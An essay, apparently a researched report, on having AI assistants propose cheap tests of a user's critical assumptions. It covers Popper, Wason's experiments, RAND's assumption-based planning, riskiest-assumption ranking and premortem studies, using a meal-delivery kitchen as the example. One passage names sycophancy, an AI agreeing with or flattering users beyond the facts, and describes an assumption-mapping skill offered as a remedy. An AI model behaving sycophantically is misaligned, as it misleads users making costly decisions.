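# AI assistants that propose cheap tests of a user's plan

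## What is a cheap falsification test, and why have an assistant propose one?

A cheap falsification test is a small trial, run before a person commits to a plan, that could show the plan rests on a false belief. Scientists, military planners and company founders all have methods for designing such tests. An AI assistant built on a large language model could propose one too, even to a user who only asked for help carrying out the plan. No study so far has tested the whole process, from the assistant naming a weak belief to the user making a better or worse decision, so the case for it has to rest on evidence about the individual steps.

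Suppose a cook plans to spend $40,000 fitting out a kitchen for a meal-delivery service that needs 120 subscribing households to stay in business. The cook has found premises and asks an assistant about the lease.

The assistant could simply help by explaining the break clause, drafting a letter asking the landlord for two rent-free months and laying out a schedule for the builders. That is probably the best reply if the cook already has 150 households on a paid waiting list. The assistant could instead list fifteen risks, such as a failed hygiene inspection, a driver who quits, the price of chicken or a rival with more money. All of them may be real, but the cook still wouldn't know which one to look into first, and a list that long is easy to agree with and then ignore.

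The assistant could instead reply that the plan depends on 120 households paying, that nothing the cook has described shows they will, and that two weeks would be enough to learn something about whether they would. It could suggest that the cook deliver leaflets to 500 households in the area and ask each for a deposit. The cook would decide beforehand how many deposits count as a pass, write that number down, and not sign the lease if fewer came in.

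A *plan* is a set of intended actions with a goal. Its *critical assumption* is the least certain of the beliefs that must be true for the plan to work. The kitchen needs electricity, but that isn't the critical assumption because nobody doubts the supply. A *falsification test* is an observation or trial with a result, stated in advance, that would count against the assumption. For the cook, that result is fewer deposits than the chosen minimum. A *cheap test* takes little money and time, and risks little reputation, compared with what the plan puts at risk. Leafleting is cheap compared with a $40,000 kitchen, but not compared with a dinner party. Reputation is part of the definition because the cook will be asking neighbours to pay for something that doesn't exist yet, and may have to return the money. Whether the test is worth running can be calculated, and depends partly on how sure the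 cook should be at the outset.

### Confirming and refuting

The word "falsification" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a general law can be refuted but never proved. One black swan disproves by deduction that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it, since the next may be black. Popper concluded that a scientific claim has to rule something out. "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is compatible with any weather. Popper (1957) wrote in *Science* that confirmations are easy to find for anyone who looks for them, and that they should count only when they follow from a risky prediction. He also wanted investigators to state beforehand which observations would refute the theory (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*), which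 is the rule the cook follows by writing down a pass mark.

Plans can seldom be refuted as cleanly as a black swan refutes "all swans are white." The cook could prove the claim "at least 120 households will subscribe" by signing up 120, but could strictly disprove it only by collecting refusals from all but 119 of the households in the area. Five hundred leaflets give only a sample, so a poor response would make the claim much less likely without disproving it.

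A prediction follows from a theory only with the help of other assumptions, so when it fails, the theory or any of those assumptions may be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* discusses this as the Duhem-Quine thesis. Perhaps the leaflet was ugly, or half the town was on holiday. Popper granted that people can always rescue a theory by blaming another assumption, and objected only to rescues that predict nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and so discovered Neptune in 1846. By that standard, the cook can reasonably blame the holiday if they leaflet again in term time with the same pass mark, but not if they sign without retesting.

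Strict refutation is rare in science as well. According to Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025), falsification is nearly always statistical, meaning that investigators take a result as evidence that a claim is false because the result would have been very improbable if the claim were true. This weaker sense of falsification is the one that fits plans.

### Why people rarely run such tests unprompted

The cook could have thought of the leaflets alone, but people mostly don't think this way. The classic evidence is a number puzzle in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three, with their reasons. After each set, he told them whether it obeyed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly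 confident. One 19-year-old student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, heard "yes" each time, and announced that the rule was to add two, when it was actually any three numbers in increasing order.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six tried an average of eight sets before their first announcement, while the 22 averaged fewer than four. Wason also calculated the ratio of sets that clashed with a student's written reasons to sets that fitted them. It averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22, of whom 15 tried no clashing sets. Some students kept a rule even after hearing that it was wrong, including a 23-year-old man who announced the same rule again at greater length.

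Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a situation doesn't look scientific. This is a broad conclusion to draw from 29 students playing an abstract game with nothing at stake. The result suggests that people may need a prompt, but not whether a prompt from an assistant would help. Encouragingly, ten of the 22 students who had announced a wrong rule got it right on their next announcement, and Wason thought it possible that hearing "no" had freed them from their first idea. He also remarked that real life has no authority to tell people they are wrong. An assistant can't do so either, because it doesn't know how many households will subscribe; it can only suggest a way of asking them.

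Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought that psychologists had judged people like Wason's students too harshly. They said the students followed a *positive test strategy*, checking cases where they expected a "yes". This differs from avoiding refutation, because someone who believes the rule is "add two" and tries 6 8 10 might get a "no". Wason designed his puzzle so that such a test always gets a "yes", since any set that rises by two also fits his actual rule, that the numbers rise.

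Elsewhere the strategy is often the quickest way to find out that one is wrong. Suppose that 100 of a region's 1,000 shops would stock a new sauce, and that the maker guesses which 100 and gets 55 right. The guess then contains 45 shops that would refuse, and leaves out 45 that would have accepted. Visiting the shops on the list turns up a mistake 45 times in 100. Visiting the 900 others turns one up 5 times in 100. In general, if a share *p* of all cases has the property, and the guess picks out a share of the same size, then

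chance that a positive test refutes the guess ÷ chance that a negative test does = (1 − *p*) / *p*

When *p*, the share of cases with the property, is one tenth and the guess is about the right size, a test where one expects success is nine times as likely to find a failure as a test where one doesn't. Testing where one expects success remains more likely to find a failure as long as *p* is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that most of what people want to predict is rare in this sense.

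The strategy fails when the guess covers only part of a broader truth. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product, when any visual advertising would work. Further television commercials will keep succeeding, so the manufacturer won't discover the mistake by running them. The strategy also fails when people ask a question that can't distinguish a true guess from a false one. In studies that Klayman and Ha review, people testing whether someone was an extrovert often asked what that person would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way.

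The cook's leaflets are a positive test, since they go to households where the cook hopes to find buyers. That seems a reasonable place to look, because the cook loses $40,000 if the expected buyers don't buy, whereas overlooking buyers in the next town only means a missed chance. The greater danger is the question the cook asks. Future subscribers will say yes to "Would you like good home cooking brought to your door?", but so will people who would never pay for it. Asking for a deposit separates the two groups much better. An assistant should therefore suggest a question that the two groups would answer differently, which matters more than whether the cook asks it where success seems likely.

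### Assistants that provoke

Sarkar proposed that software do some of this questioning in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, a 2024 essay from Microsoft Research. His "AI as provocateur" criticises the user's report instead of writing it, asks what the user has assumed, and may ask whether the work is worth doing. The essay contains no experiment. Sarkar drew on research in education, where software that maps arguments has helped students, and conceded that those results might not carry over to office work. He also warned that constant criticism would frustrate users, and noted that nobody had benchmark tasks for judging a provocateur.

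*It makes you think* (2025) later reported a small trial in which 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI system that supplied criteria, short critiques and alternatives. The researchers saw qualitative signs of critical thinking and left measuring any effect to later work. The critiques addressed the AI's own suggestions, so the study offers evidence about how people treat an assistant's output but little evidence about how they treat their own plans. Critiques like these can also prompt reflection without providing new information, which is the reason to add a test. The cook might think hard about whether 120 households will subscribe and be no better informed afterwards.

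People already share instructions for getting assistants to find and test assumptions. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) recommends that users with a high-stakes or assumption-heavy task ask for critique and for a premortem, in which planners suppose that the plan has already failed and write down why. In its running example, a board is deciding on a $5 million expansion, and a prompt asks which assumptions would matter most before approval. Loweimi and colleagues say that the tutorial is not a benchmarking study and that the principles it borrows are not evidence that a prompt works.

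Others have packaged the procedure as a "skill", a file of instructions that a user adds to an assistant. With ClawHub's *Assumption Test Planner*, the assistant separates known facts from guesses and ranks the plan's assumptions. It then designs a 7 to 14 day plan with one light test for each of the top few assumptions and thresholds for pass, fail and inconclusive, and must state which decision changes with each result. With SkillsMP's *assumption-mapper*, the assistant scores each assumption from 1 to 5 on how much damage it would do if wrong and on how much evidence supports it, then suggests the cheapest test. Its author presents it as a remedy for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support.

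As written, both are close to the third reply to the cook, and the ClawHub version is closer because it sets thresholds in advance. Neither comes with evidence that it improved anyone's decisions. Some of the suggested tests are also weak. One option in *assumption-mapper* is an hour's conversation with three people in the target market. The cook would learn something from three friendly conversations about what people eat on weeknights, but almost nothing about whether 120 households will pay.

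### Three things to trust too much

The test is meant to catch overconfidence in the plan itself, which could lead the cook to sign the lease because the idea feels right.

The cook can also trust the assistant too much. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right; *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines both terms this way. Suppose there is enough demand, but the building can't get permission for a kitchen extractor. The assistant names demand as the risk, and the cook collects enough deposits to pass the test but loses the money anyway. The assistant's question led the cook to test their confidence in demand, but it also left them more confident in bad advice. So evidence that people doubt their own plans more doesn't show that they rely on AI more wisely. Good performance doesn't show this either, because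 someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without judging any of it.

Finally, a plan can pass a test too easily for the result to count as much support. Mayo holds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Deposits from the cook's relatives don't meet this requirement, because relatives would pay whether or not strangers would. Comparing a claim with a weak rival doesn't meet it either. Mayo discusses a case in which a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so seems to favour "90% of swans are white", although it has hardly tested the second claim. Similarly, five deposits would refute the idea that nobody wants the meals but would not show whether 120 households do.

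Many Bayesians, whom Mayo is arguing against, dispute part of this. They hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under the competing claims, not on how the investigator set up the test. On that view, a given number of deposits is the same evidence whether or not the cook wrote down a pass mark. The mark would still be useful, because the cook wants the kitchen and also judges the result, and without a written number could decide afterwards that almost any response was promising.

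## How is the assumption a plan depends on most found?

In the meal-delivery example, the assistant immediately chose to test the assumption about the 120 households. If it had picked the extractor or the builders, the cook would have spent two weeks testing something that mattered less. Planners have several procedures for making this choice. In most of them, planners list the beliefs behind the plan, then judge how much of the plan would fail if each belief were false and how likely it is to be false. The most detailed procedure comes from RAND, an American research institute that began developing it for the US Army in 1987.

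### RAND's five steps

In its Army 21 process, the Army tried to plan thirty years ahead by extending current trends. RAND's researchers doubted that trends would hold for so long, and started instead from the assumptions behind the existing plan, which planners could know. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides this method into five steps.

Planners first list the plan's assumptions and keep the important ones. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies the plan. By RAND's test, it is important if its being false would force significant changes to the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies. That assumption isn't important by this test, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to fight that way, because it would operate in much the same way if it had to fight some war alone. The Army also assumed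 that its long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption is important because the Army would need a different way of fighting if they weren't.

The second step is to find which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers. For Army 21, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking after thirty years' sleep and guessing the Army's new role by asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The exercise was meant to stop the experts from extrapolating from the news. From these questions, the researchers learned which changes the experts thought could matter. They compared the changes with a list of 23 assumptions and picked four for closer study, including the one about long-range weapons. When planners still have too many assumptions, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, roughly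 importance multiplied by the probability that the assumption will fail in the period. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), uses "load-bearing" instead of "important".

The other three steps prepare for the possibility that an assumption fails. A *signpost* is an event that clearly shows an assumption weakening, a *shaping action* is meant to keep the assumption true, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. Dewar illustrates them with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio. The weather forecast is a signpost, phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow their car on Friday if yours breaks down is a hedging action.

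Dewar and colleagues also retell a business example from Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View*. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a platform costing billions of dollars at the Troll gas field, and the case for it assumed that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35 percent of their market open to Soviet gas. If relations improved, they might drop that limit and import large amounts of cheap gas. Shell's planners therefore watched for reformers in Moscow, and had Mikhail Gorbachev on their list of possible leaders before he came to power. As hedges, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and declined to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. The example shows the steps clearly, but people retell stories like this because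 they ended well.

Of these three steps, a signpost is the closest to a test, but planners have to wait for it. To decide whether waiting is safe, Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be a warning and whether it will leave enough time to act. The cook's natural signpost is slow sales in the first few months, but by then the $40,000 will be gone. The cook needs a warning before signing the lease, and the leaflets are in effect a way to get one. Iley and Bil (2015), in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, compare RAND's method with Critical Assumption Planning, in which founders design tests of their critical assumptions, run them and then reassess the venture. This second method is closer to what the assistant is doing for the cook.

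### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The dinner plan might also assume that the guest likes seafood. Dewar points out that a planner could easily overlook this assumption, even though a seafood allergy would ruin the evening and the planner could check by asking the guest one question. Dewar and colleagues print nine sample assumptions from Army 21 and judge only the unstated ones to be arguably important.

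RAND's researchers later worked out a way to look for such assumptions in a written plan. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed applied it to the Army's concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. They noticed that Army documents used "will" both for what the world would be like and for what the Army would do. So they collected the sentences containing "will", added the few that used words such as "can", "may", "must" and "therefore", and sorted them into statements about the world and about the Army's actions. Then they tried to join each statement about the world to an action with a "therefore".

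When a statement about the world had no action attached, the Army usually hadn't yet decided what to do about it. An action with no matching statement usually rested on a reason that nobody had written down. For example, the Army planned to link its sensors directly to its weapons, on the unstated assumption that the less time between detecting a target and shooting at it, the better. Once someone has written that assumption down, it's easier to see how it could be false, since soldiers also need time to check that the target isn't on their own side.

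The same sorting works on the cook's plan. "I will hire two drivers for the evenings" has no "because", and seems to assume that households want their meals delivered at dinner time. "I will sign a five-year lease" assumes that demand will last. Dewar and colleagues suggest concentrating on sentences that express a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" reveals more than a promise to produce excellent soldiers, because no army sets out to produce bad ones. Likewise, "I will use fresh ingredients" reveals little, but if the cook writes "I will sell only by subscription", she is giving up one-off orders and must believe that enough people would rather subscribe.

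Others filter the list with a test very like RAND's importance test. In the University of Udine's *Assumption Surfacing*, planners write an opposite beside each assumption and delete the pair if which one is true would make little difference to their choice. Marshall (2011), a retired brigadier general, recommends in *The Joker Is Wild* asking "So what?" of every assumption in a military plan. Marshall complained that American planning doctrine required assumptions to be valid but gave officers no method for judging whether they were.

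Dewar also suggests showing the finished list to an outsider, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. People like to add what someone else has missed. An assistant could review the cook's list in this way, and the cook, who knows the town, could review a list that the assistant wrote.

### Working back from the profit

RAND's researchers had long planning documents to read, but someone starting a business may have only a page describing what they hope will happen. Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan, two business school professors, designed a method for that situation in *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995), using the Japanese company Kao's entry into floppy disks as their example. The planner starts with the profit that would make the venture worthwhile and works backwards to what must be true for the venture to earn it.

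McGrath and MacMillan later showed the arithmetic using a proposed toy shop in Sacramento, in a book reviewed by Leavy (2009) in *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives*. They supposed the owner would want to earn $250,000 a year before tax.

- If half of the shop's revenue is profit, it must sell $500,000 worth of toys.
- At $25 a toy, that is 20,000 toys.
- At two toys per purchase, that is 10,000 buyers.
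- If they all come in the eight weeks before the holidays, that is 1,250 buyers a week. (The review prints 1,125, but its next figure only follows from 1,250.)
- If one visitor in five buys something, 6,250 people must visit each week, or nearly 900 a day.

The shop had 3,100 square feet of floor space. The owner would have to sell about 20,000 toys, or one for every three of the roughly 60,000 children under nine in the Sacramento area, so the plan looks doubtful even before any money is spent.

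The calculation also shows which guesses matter. McGrath and MacMillan assume that "the bulk" of sales fall in those eight weeks, but the calculation puts all of them there. If 70 percent did, the shop would need 4,375 visitors a week, which sounds less absurd. If only one visitor in ten bought anything, it would need 12,500. Marshall would also have officers rate each assumption's sensitivity, meaning whether a small change in it makes a large difference to the result.

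The cook's figure of 120 households could come from a calculation like this. Suppose rent, loan repayments and the cook's own wage come to $9,600 a month, and each household pays $200 a month and costs $120 in food, packaging and delivery. Each household then contributes $80, so it takes 120 households to cover the $9,600.

McGrath and MacMillan then tie the assumptions to milestones, or checkpoints, where the planner finds out whether they hold before paying for the next stage. McGrath gives an example in IdeaScale's 2021 post *Discovering Perfectly Predictable Mistakes*. A writer wants to earn $100,000 a year from a newsletter that costs $10 a month. After fees of about 16 percent, that takes 992 subscribers. The first checkpoint is a free newsletter, because if nobody signs up for that, few will pay. The second tests what share of the free readers will pay. If the writer expected 20 percent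 and gets 2 percent, the plan needs roughly 50,000 free readers instead of 5,000. Leavy adds that teams can often save money by moving the cheap checkpoints earlier.

Planners are also supposed to write down their assumptions because people forget them. In *Discovery Driven Planning*, McGrath (2008) reports research by Russell Ackoff in which the average company forgot half the assumptions behind an important decision in about six weeks. In the 2021 post, McGrath writes that nobody could remember any of them after six weeks. McGrath doesn't identify the study in either place, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the advice still seems sensible.

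Working backwards reveals only the assumptions that appear as numbers in the sum, so it would miss the assumption that the cook will get permission for an extractor. The cook would also need to read through the plan.

### Ranking the list

Product designers usually rank assumptions on a grid by how much the plan depends on each one and how little evidence there is for it. They first test the assumptions that rank high on both. In the slides *When You're Innovating, a RAT is Your Best Friend*, the designer fills the grid by asking whether people want the product, whether the team can make it and whether it would make money. The assumption-mapper skill follows the same pattern, using two scores from 1 to 5.

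Testing the highest-ranked assumption is known as the "riskiest assumption test". The website ModelThinkers traces the first formal definition to a 2016 article, "The MVP is dead. Long live RAT.", which it credits to Rik Ingram. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that a company can release to learn from its customers. The article contrasted the new test with an MVP, since a founder can often test the riskiest belief without building a product.

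The idea is much older than the name, as ModelThinkers acknowledges. In *A dialectical approach to strategic planning*, Mason (1969) wanted planning techniques to expose a plan's assumptions so that managers could reconsider them. By 1993, Dewar and colleagues ranked assumptions by multiplying importance by the probability of failure, and Dewar's 2002 book charts assumptions by importance and uncertainty. Insight Logic's *Assumption Mapping* (2010) describes placing assumptions by certainty and importance, six years before the article about the RAT. It is hard to name a single inventor, but the person who coined the acronym shouldn't be credited with the ranking.

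Six assumptions behind the cook's plan might look like this. The figures are invented, and "loss" means what the cook would lose by discovering the mistake only after fitting out the kitchen.

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Chance × loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 120 households will subscribe | 50% | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| Most subscribers will stay for a year | 40% | $30,000 | $12,000 |
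| Each household will cost no more than $120 a month to serve | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| The building can get permission for an extractor | 10% | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| The builders will finish within budget | 35% | $8,000 | $2,800 |
| Two reliable drivers will work for the planned wage | 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 |

RAND's importance test would probably remove the assumption about drivers before any scoring, since the cook could pay a courier and keep the rest of the plan. The assumption about demand ranks first, as the assistant supposed.

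A fairly small change in one estimate can reverse this order. Suppose the cook has heard enough enthusiasm from neighbours to put the chance of too few subscribers at 30 percent instead of 50. The first row falls to $10,800, and the assumption that subscribers will stay moves to the top. The order changes when the first probability drops below one third, and two sensible people could easily disagree by that much. The leaflets would then be the wrong test, because a deposit shows that a household is willing to start but is weak evidence that it will still be paying in the autumn. To find out whether households stay, the cook might have to rent a kitchen by the hour and feed twenty of them for two months.

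The extractor's estimate would have to change more for it to reach the top, but one conversation could be enough. If the landlord mentions that the council turned down the last tenant's application, the cook might raise the chance of refusal from 10 percent to 60. That would raise the row to $21,600 and make a call to the planning office the best next step.

Designers rank assumptions by lack of evidence, whereas the table uses the chance that an assumption is false, and the two can differ. The cook may have good evidence from other tradespeople that about a third of small building jobs run over budget. That risk is worrying, but two more weeks of asking around wouldn't change the estimate much, so the sensible response is to keep some money back. The cook has almost no evidence about demand, so a test could change that estimate a lot. A high score therefore shows that an assumption is dangerous,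 but whether a test would help depends on the value of information.

Scores like these also involve a lot of guesswork that the numbers don't show. *The value of testing riskiest assumptions* (2022), a post on a British government blog, recommends that teams score assumptions together and invite criticism of the evidence behind the scores, partly because this reveals who knows what. An assistant that scores alone and reports only the assumption it picks would lose that benefit. If it showed the cook the 10 percent for the extractor and the reason for it, the cook could mention the last tenant. The post also says the exercise is less useful for small, well-understood problems, which is another reason for an assistant not to do it for every request.

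### Linked assumptions and missing ones

The last column of the table adds up to $43,400, more than the whole kitchen costs, because the rows overlap. If the council refuses permission, the cook loses $36,000 and can't lose the same money again if nobody subscribes. Multiplying row by row treats each assumption as if the others were true.

An error in one assumption can also make another less likely to be true. If serving a household costs $136 a month instead of $120, as the third row assumes, each household contributes $64 and the cook needs 150 subscribers instead of 120, so the first row is less likely to hold. A deposit count that would pass if the cook needed 120 subscribers might fail if the cook needed 150. The cook should probably check the costs, which takes an afternoon, before choosing a pass mark for the leaflets.

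A single event can also break several assumptions at once. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union, whose break-up would have undermined American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and NATO. For the cook, such an event might be a supermarket launching cheap ready meals, which would put off new subscribers and tempt away existing ones. The chance of all six assumptions holding would be about 10 percent if they were independent, but it could be as high as 50 percent if they tended to fail together, even with every number in the table unchanged. An assistant that checks the list one row at a time could miss the supermarket because it isn't on the list.

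Dewar and colleagues also concede that there is no way to know whether a list of assumptions is complete. In the Force XXI study, researchers who specialized in this work found 51 stated assumptions and 21 unstated ones. When they sent the list to Army planners, the planners proposed about three dozen more, including one as basic as the Army being able to afford the plan. The plan's developers had not yet reviewed these additions, so some may not have been assumptions the plan really depended on. Premortems work in the opposite direction, starting with the plan's failure.

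Planners can also create new assumptions while dealing with old ones. Dewar describes a manufacturer that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factory, which makes its plan depend on interest rates staying steady for three years. If the cook responds to weak demand by cutting the price, the plan gains a new assumption about costs, and the assumptions need to be ranked again. Iley and Bil criticise RAND's method because it has no explicit step for reviewing assumptions after the planning is over or for asking what could cause each one to fail.

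There is little evidence that any of these methods picks the right assumption. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over the years could do so only if a rival plan ran beside it. They proposed judging the method by whether planners found it useful, and on that basis called it a success. But planners might find an exercise useful because it produced a good discussion, even if it led them to the wrong assumption.

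Dewar's book offers cases instead. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed that the company should think about a downturn, and the market turned before it had finished doing so. The team had identified an assumption that failed, but plenty of people without a method were also worried about the boom by then. The assumption about long-range weapons that RAND identified in 1987 had become more secure by 2002. Flagging it wasn't therefore a mistake, since a vulnerable assumption is only one that could fail. But this means that neither the failure nor the survival of a flagged assumption counts clearly against the method, which makes the method hard to test.

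A fairer trial would give old plans with known outcomes to two groups of planners, one using a ranking method and one relying on ordinary judgement, and compare how often each group named the assumption that failed. Neither RAND's reports nor Leavy's review of discovery-driven planning describes a trial of this kind. The hard part would be marking the answers, because a failed business usually had several false assumptions, and someone who didn't know the planners' choices would have to decide which one caused the failure.

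## Does imagining that a plan has failed reveal its real faults?

While RAND's planners ask what could make a plan's assumptions false, Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, starts from an imagined failure and asks what caused it. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a short meeting that a team holds after learning the plan and before starting work.

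1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
3. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others reads out a different one, until the group has recorded them all.
4. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

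In this exercise, the leader treats the failure as certain and asks only for reasons. The cook can honestly answer "it will probably be fine" when asked what might go wrong with the kitchen, but not when asked to imagine that it closed last November. According to *Pre-Mortem*, a US government training sheet, Klein thinks that people who worry about a plan in the ordinary way still assume it will work, and so overlook some of its flaws. Because the leader asks only for reasons, the group also doesn't have to argue about how likely failure is or balance each weakness against a strength.

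Much of Klein's case for the method rests on how people behave in groups. Patty McDermott of MITRE, an American research organisation, attended a class he taught in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda, which had some oddities, and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, but when he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up.

His 2007 article has a similar story about a team preparing software for military planners. During the premortem, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In both stories, somebody knew about the fault before the exercise began. The stories are good evidence that people keep quiet in meetings, but weaker evidence that imagining a failure reveals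 faults nobody has noticed.

### The 30 percent figure

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to give reasons for an event, either imagining that it had certainly happened or considering that it might happen. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, certainty raised the number of reasons by about 30 percent. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were good.

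Klein reported the result differently, writing that looking back from an imagined outcome makes people 30 percent better able "to correctly identify reasons" for what will happen. The study only counted reasons, so it couldn't support the word "correctly". Others have exaggerated the finding further, and Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a skill for AI agents, warns users against quoting it as "30% better decisions".

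The number of reasons a premortem produces doesn't show whether it found more real faults. Suppose the cook lists ten reasons when asked what might go wrong, two of which are real faults, and a premortem produces 13. If the three extra reasons are all mistaken, the share of real faults drops from 20 percent to about 15, and the cook has more to check for no gain. If one of the three is real, the cook has found three real faults instead of two, which could easily be worth the extra checking.

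### Lower confidence

Later studies mostly measured confidence in the plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. *The premortem* reports that the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list. Veinott and colleagues credited both treating the failure as certain and leaving out the plan's strengths. But a list of cons also leaves out the strengths, so most of the extra drop may have come from treating the failure as certain.

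The students then proposed solutions, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group, where it had fallen furthest. The students had learned nothing new about whether the solutions would work. Nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show whether the students judged it more accurately before the premortem, after it, or after proposing solutions. One of the three researchers had invented the premortem method.

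A drop in confidence is an improvement only if the confidence was too high. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and results. When a well-calibrated planner gives each of 100 plans an 80 percent chance of success, about 80 succeed. Suppose a premortem lowers a planner's estimate from 80 percent to 60. The new estimate is much more accurate if only half of such plans succeed, but too pessimistic if 80 percent do. People are often overconfident about their plans, so the drop may usually be in the right direction. But if a premortem lowers the estimate for every plan by 20 points, good or bad, it won't help anyone decide which plan to abandon.

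Product on Purpose lists better calibration among the effects of premortems that research supports, and cites the flu study as the direct evidence, but that study measured confidence, not calibration. Product on Purpose also acknowledges that there is no strong evidence that premortems make projects more successful.

Lower confidence can also come with worse explanations. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise.

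The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. They gave people a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction, and found no difference between the groups in how many took it.

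An outside cause can still be the true one, since a fantasy football player's results do depend on the weather. For someone choosing a test, whether they control the cause matters less than whether they could find out about it beforehand. The cook can't check an explanation like "We were unlucky," but can ask households for deposits to find out how many want the meals, even though the cook doesn't control that number.

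### Comparing the reasons with a real failure

One experiment compared the risks people listed with what had gone wrong in a real project. In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. The researchers trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, then gave every team the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously gone off only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to list the risks and recommend changes.

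Senior faculty members scored the teams' work without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The scenario came from a historical case, so the faculty members could also check which teams had named the surprises that occurred in the real project. *The premortem* reports that the premortem teams produced more quality risks and more effective changes to the plan, and were better at naming the real surprises.

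This is the best evidence that a premortem finds real faults, but it concerns only one torpedo. The 101 people worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, or about ten for each technique. The premortem also didn't clearly win on everything. Gallop's dissertation, also called *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that it was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests". The definition of quality is an odd fit for ordinary plans, because the most likely reason for the cook's kitchen to fail, too few subscribers, isn't creative. And a team could name the real surprise in a long list without giving it more attention than the rest.

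Experience outside the laboratory is favourable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of use at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly recommended the technique for identifying risks. The association chose to study premortems because project teams at the site already thought highly of them.

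*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams at the start of year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams made their games simpler. The others may have decided that their other remedies were enough, but a team can describe a fault accurately and still not remove it from the plan.

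Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that participants may also use a premortem to water down a plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They add that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside.

### When an assistant writes the reasons

An assistant can list reasons for a plan's failure in seconds. In April 2025 Klein published an essay on whether AI can do premortems. According to You On AI's *The Pre-Mortem Technique*, his main objection is that AI can't reproduce what a team gains by doing the exercise in person. Team members learn how the others judge risk, feel safer disagreeing, and build a shared picture of the project that helps them coordinate when trouble comes.

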